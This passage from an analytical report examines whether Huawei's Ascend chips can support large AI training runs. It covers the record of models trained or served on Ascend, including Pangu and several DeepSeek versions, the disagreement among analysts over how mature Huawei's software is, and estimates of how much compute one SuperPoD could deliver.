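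Large optical networks bring further risks, because each cable needs modules that convert electrical signals to light. Xu said that Huawei had made its optical connections 100 times more reliable. TechNode reports that Huawei's planned 4,096-chip system, based on its next chip, the Ascend 960, will use 5,500 larger units instead of 40,000 conventional optical modules (almost ten per chip). Huawei expects the system to be available 99.8 percent of the time. It has not published a failure rate for Ascends in a long training run, so the choice of row in the table remains a guess.

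### What developers have trained on Ascend

Reports that a model was "trained on Ascend" can refer to very different amounts of work. They may mean pre-training, which builds the model from scratch and usually takes most of the computing, or only post-training, such as fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been pre-trained.

| Model | Work on Ascend | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Full training on about 6,000 chips | Completed, according to Huawei in 2025 |
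| DeepSeek R2 | Full training | Attempted without success |
| DeepSeek V4, 1.6 trillion parameters | Post-training on 1,000 910Cs | Completed, according to the Shenzhen government in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Inference | In use by December 2026 |
| DeepSeek V5 | Full training on the Ascend 950 | Reportedly planned for 2027 |

The R2 case is the strongest evidence against Ascend. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. An experienced developer with the manufacturer's support could normally fix simple configuration mistakes. Epoch AI presents the case as an example of weak software but does not say whether the software, the network or the chips caused the failure.

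Pangu shows that full training on thousands of Ascends was possible in 2025. However, Huawei designed the chips, the software and the model, so the result is weak evidence of how easily another company could do the same. According to Li's report, Huawei said in July 2026 that its 384-chip system was the only SuperPoD in China to have trained a state-of-the-art model. Li does not name the model, and Tao reports only that the system is capable of such training.

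The V4 case is more informative than an ordinary fine-tuning job. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes it as full-parameter post-training, meaning that the team updated every parameter instead of a small added part. The chips must hold the parameters, the calculated changes and some running averages, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. For 1.6 trillion parameters that is 26 terabytes, which fits in the 128 terabytes of memory on 1,000 910Cs. The system therefore performed the same kinds of calculation as in pre-training, on a very large model. Pre-training would have taken much longer and probably used many more chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) covers the same result but notes that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

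DeepSeek has gone furthest with inference. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December the company published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. This is good evidence that the chips work reliably enough for a commercial service, but it does not show that thousands of them can train one model together.

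DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei Ascend chips, which could extend the partnership from inference to full training (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). This implies that DeepSeek did not pre-train V4 mainly on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources quoted by a Chinese newspaper, so the report is at most evidence of intent.

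Analysts disagree about how ready Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, perhaps by 2027. They also write that, despite Pangu, Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips can train or run models. The more optimistic view has good support for inference, where DeepSeek has working products, but the public record of pre-training by an outside developer still consists mainly of one failed attempt and one plan.

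The lack of successful examples does not prove that the chips are incapable. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they could get them, but said these developers could train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. A developer with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to risk training on Chinese ones. If DeepSeek completes V5 on Ascend, that will be far better evidence of what the chips can do than any specification.

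### How much one SuperPoD could train

Suppose a developer had all 8,192 chips of the announced SuperPoD, each of the top 36-core grade, and ran them for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation:

8,192 × 1.034 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 90 × 86,400 = 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Each assumption is favourable to Huawei. The table changes them one at a time and then together.

| Assumption changed | Operations in 90 days |
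|---|---|
| None | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Training at FP16 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 32-core grade, as in the listed SuperPoD | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 28-core grade | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 40% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 15% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| One-tenth of the time lost to failures | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 32-core grade, 15% utilisation and one-tenth lost | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The same at FP16 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| One listed system of 1,024 chips, 32-core grade, 30% utilisation | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

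The number format and utilisation matter most, and they are linked. Switching from FP16 to FP8 nearly doubles the peak but does not speed up the network, so chips spend a larger share of their time waiting. A developer who reaches 30 percent utilisation at FP16 will probably reach less at FP8. The Pangu run used chips without FP8, so it does not show what utilisation a 950 would reach with FP8.

Even if the full SuperPoD does not exist, a developer could carry out such a run by connecting eight of the listed 1,024-chip systems through an ordinary data-centre network, much as Nvidia's customers connect racks. Utilisation would then depend on how much traffic crossed between the systems.

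DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operations rule, so even most of the unfavourable cases would provide enough compute to repeat its training run. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, about twice the favourable case. Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, or 25 times the favourable case. The leading models of late 2026 have probably used more, but their developers rarely disclose enough for a good estimate.

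Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take about 207,000 top-grade 950DTs at 30 percent utilisation, nearly two-thirds of the 320,000 950DTs of all grades that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. With the 32-core grade, 15 percent utilisation and a tenth of the time lost, it would take about 520,000, more than the year's expected output.

The largest training run possible on Ascend depends on how many chips one developer can bring together, which Huawei has not disclosed. Huawei says it has deployed about 1,000 of its 384-chip systems, which use the older 910C. At 30 percent utilisation, these systems could together perform 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than Grok 4 needed, but they belong to many different customers. In September 2025 Xu counted more than 300 systems among more than 20 customers, an average of about 15 systems, or 5,800 chips, each. A customer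 with 15 systems could perform about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the Grok 4 estimate, though some customers surely own many more.
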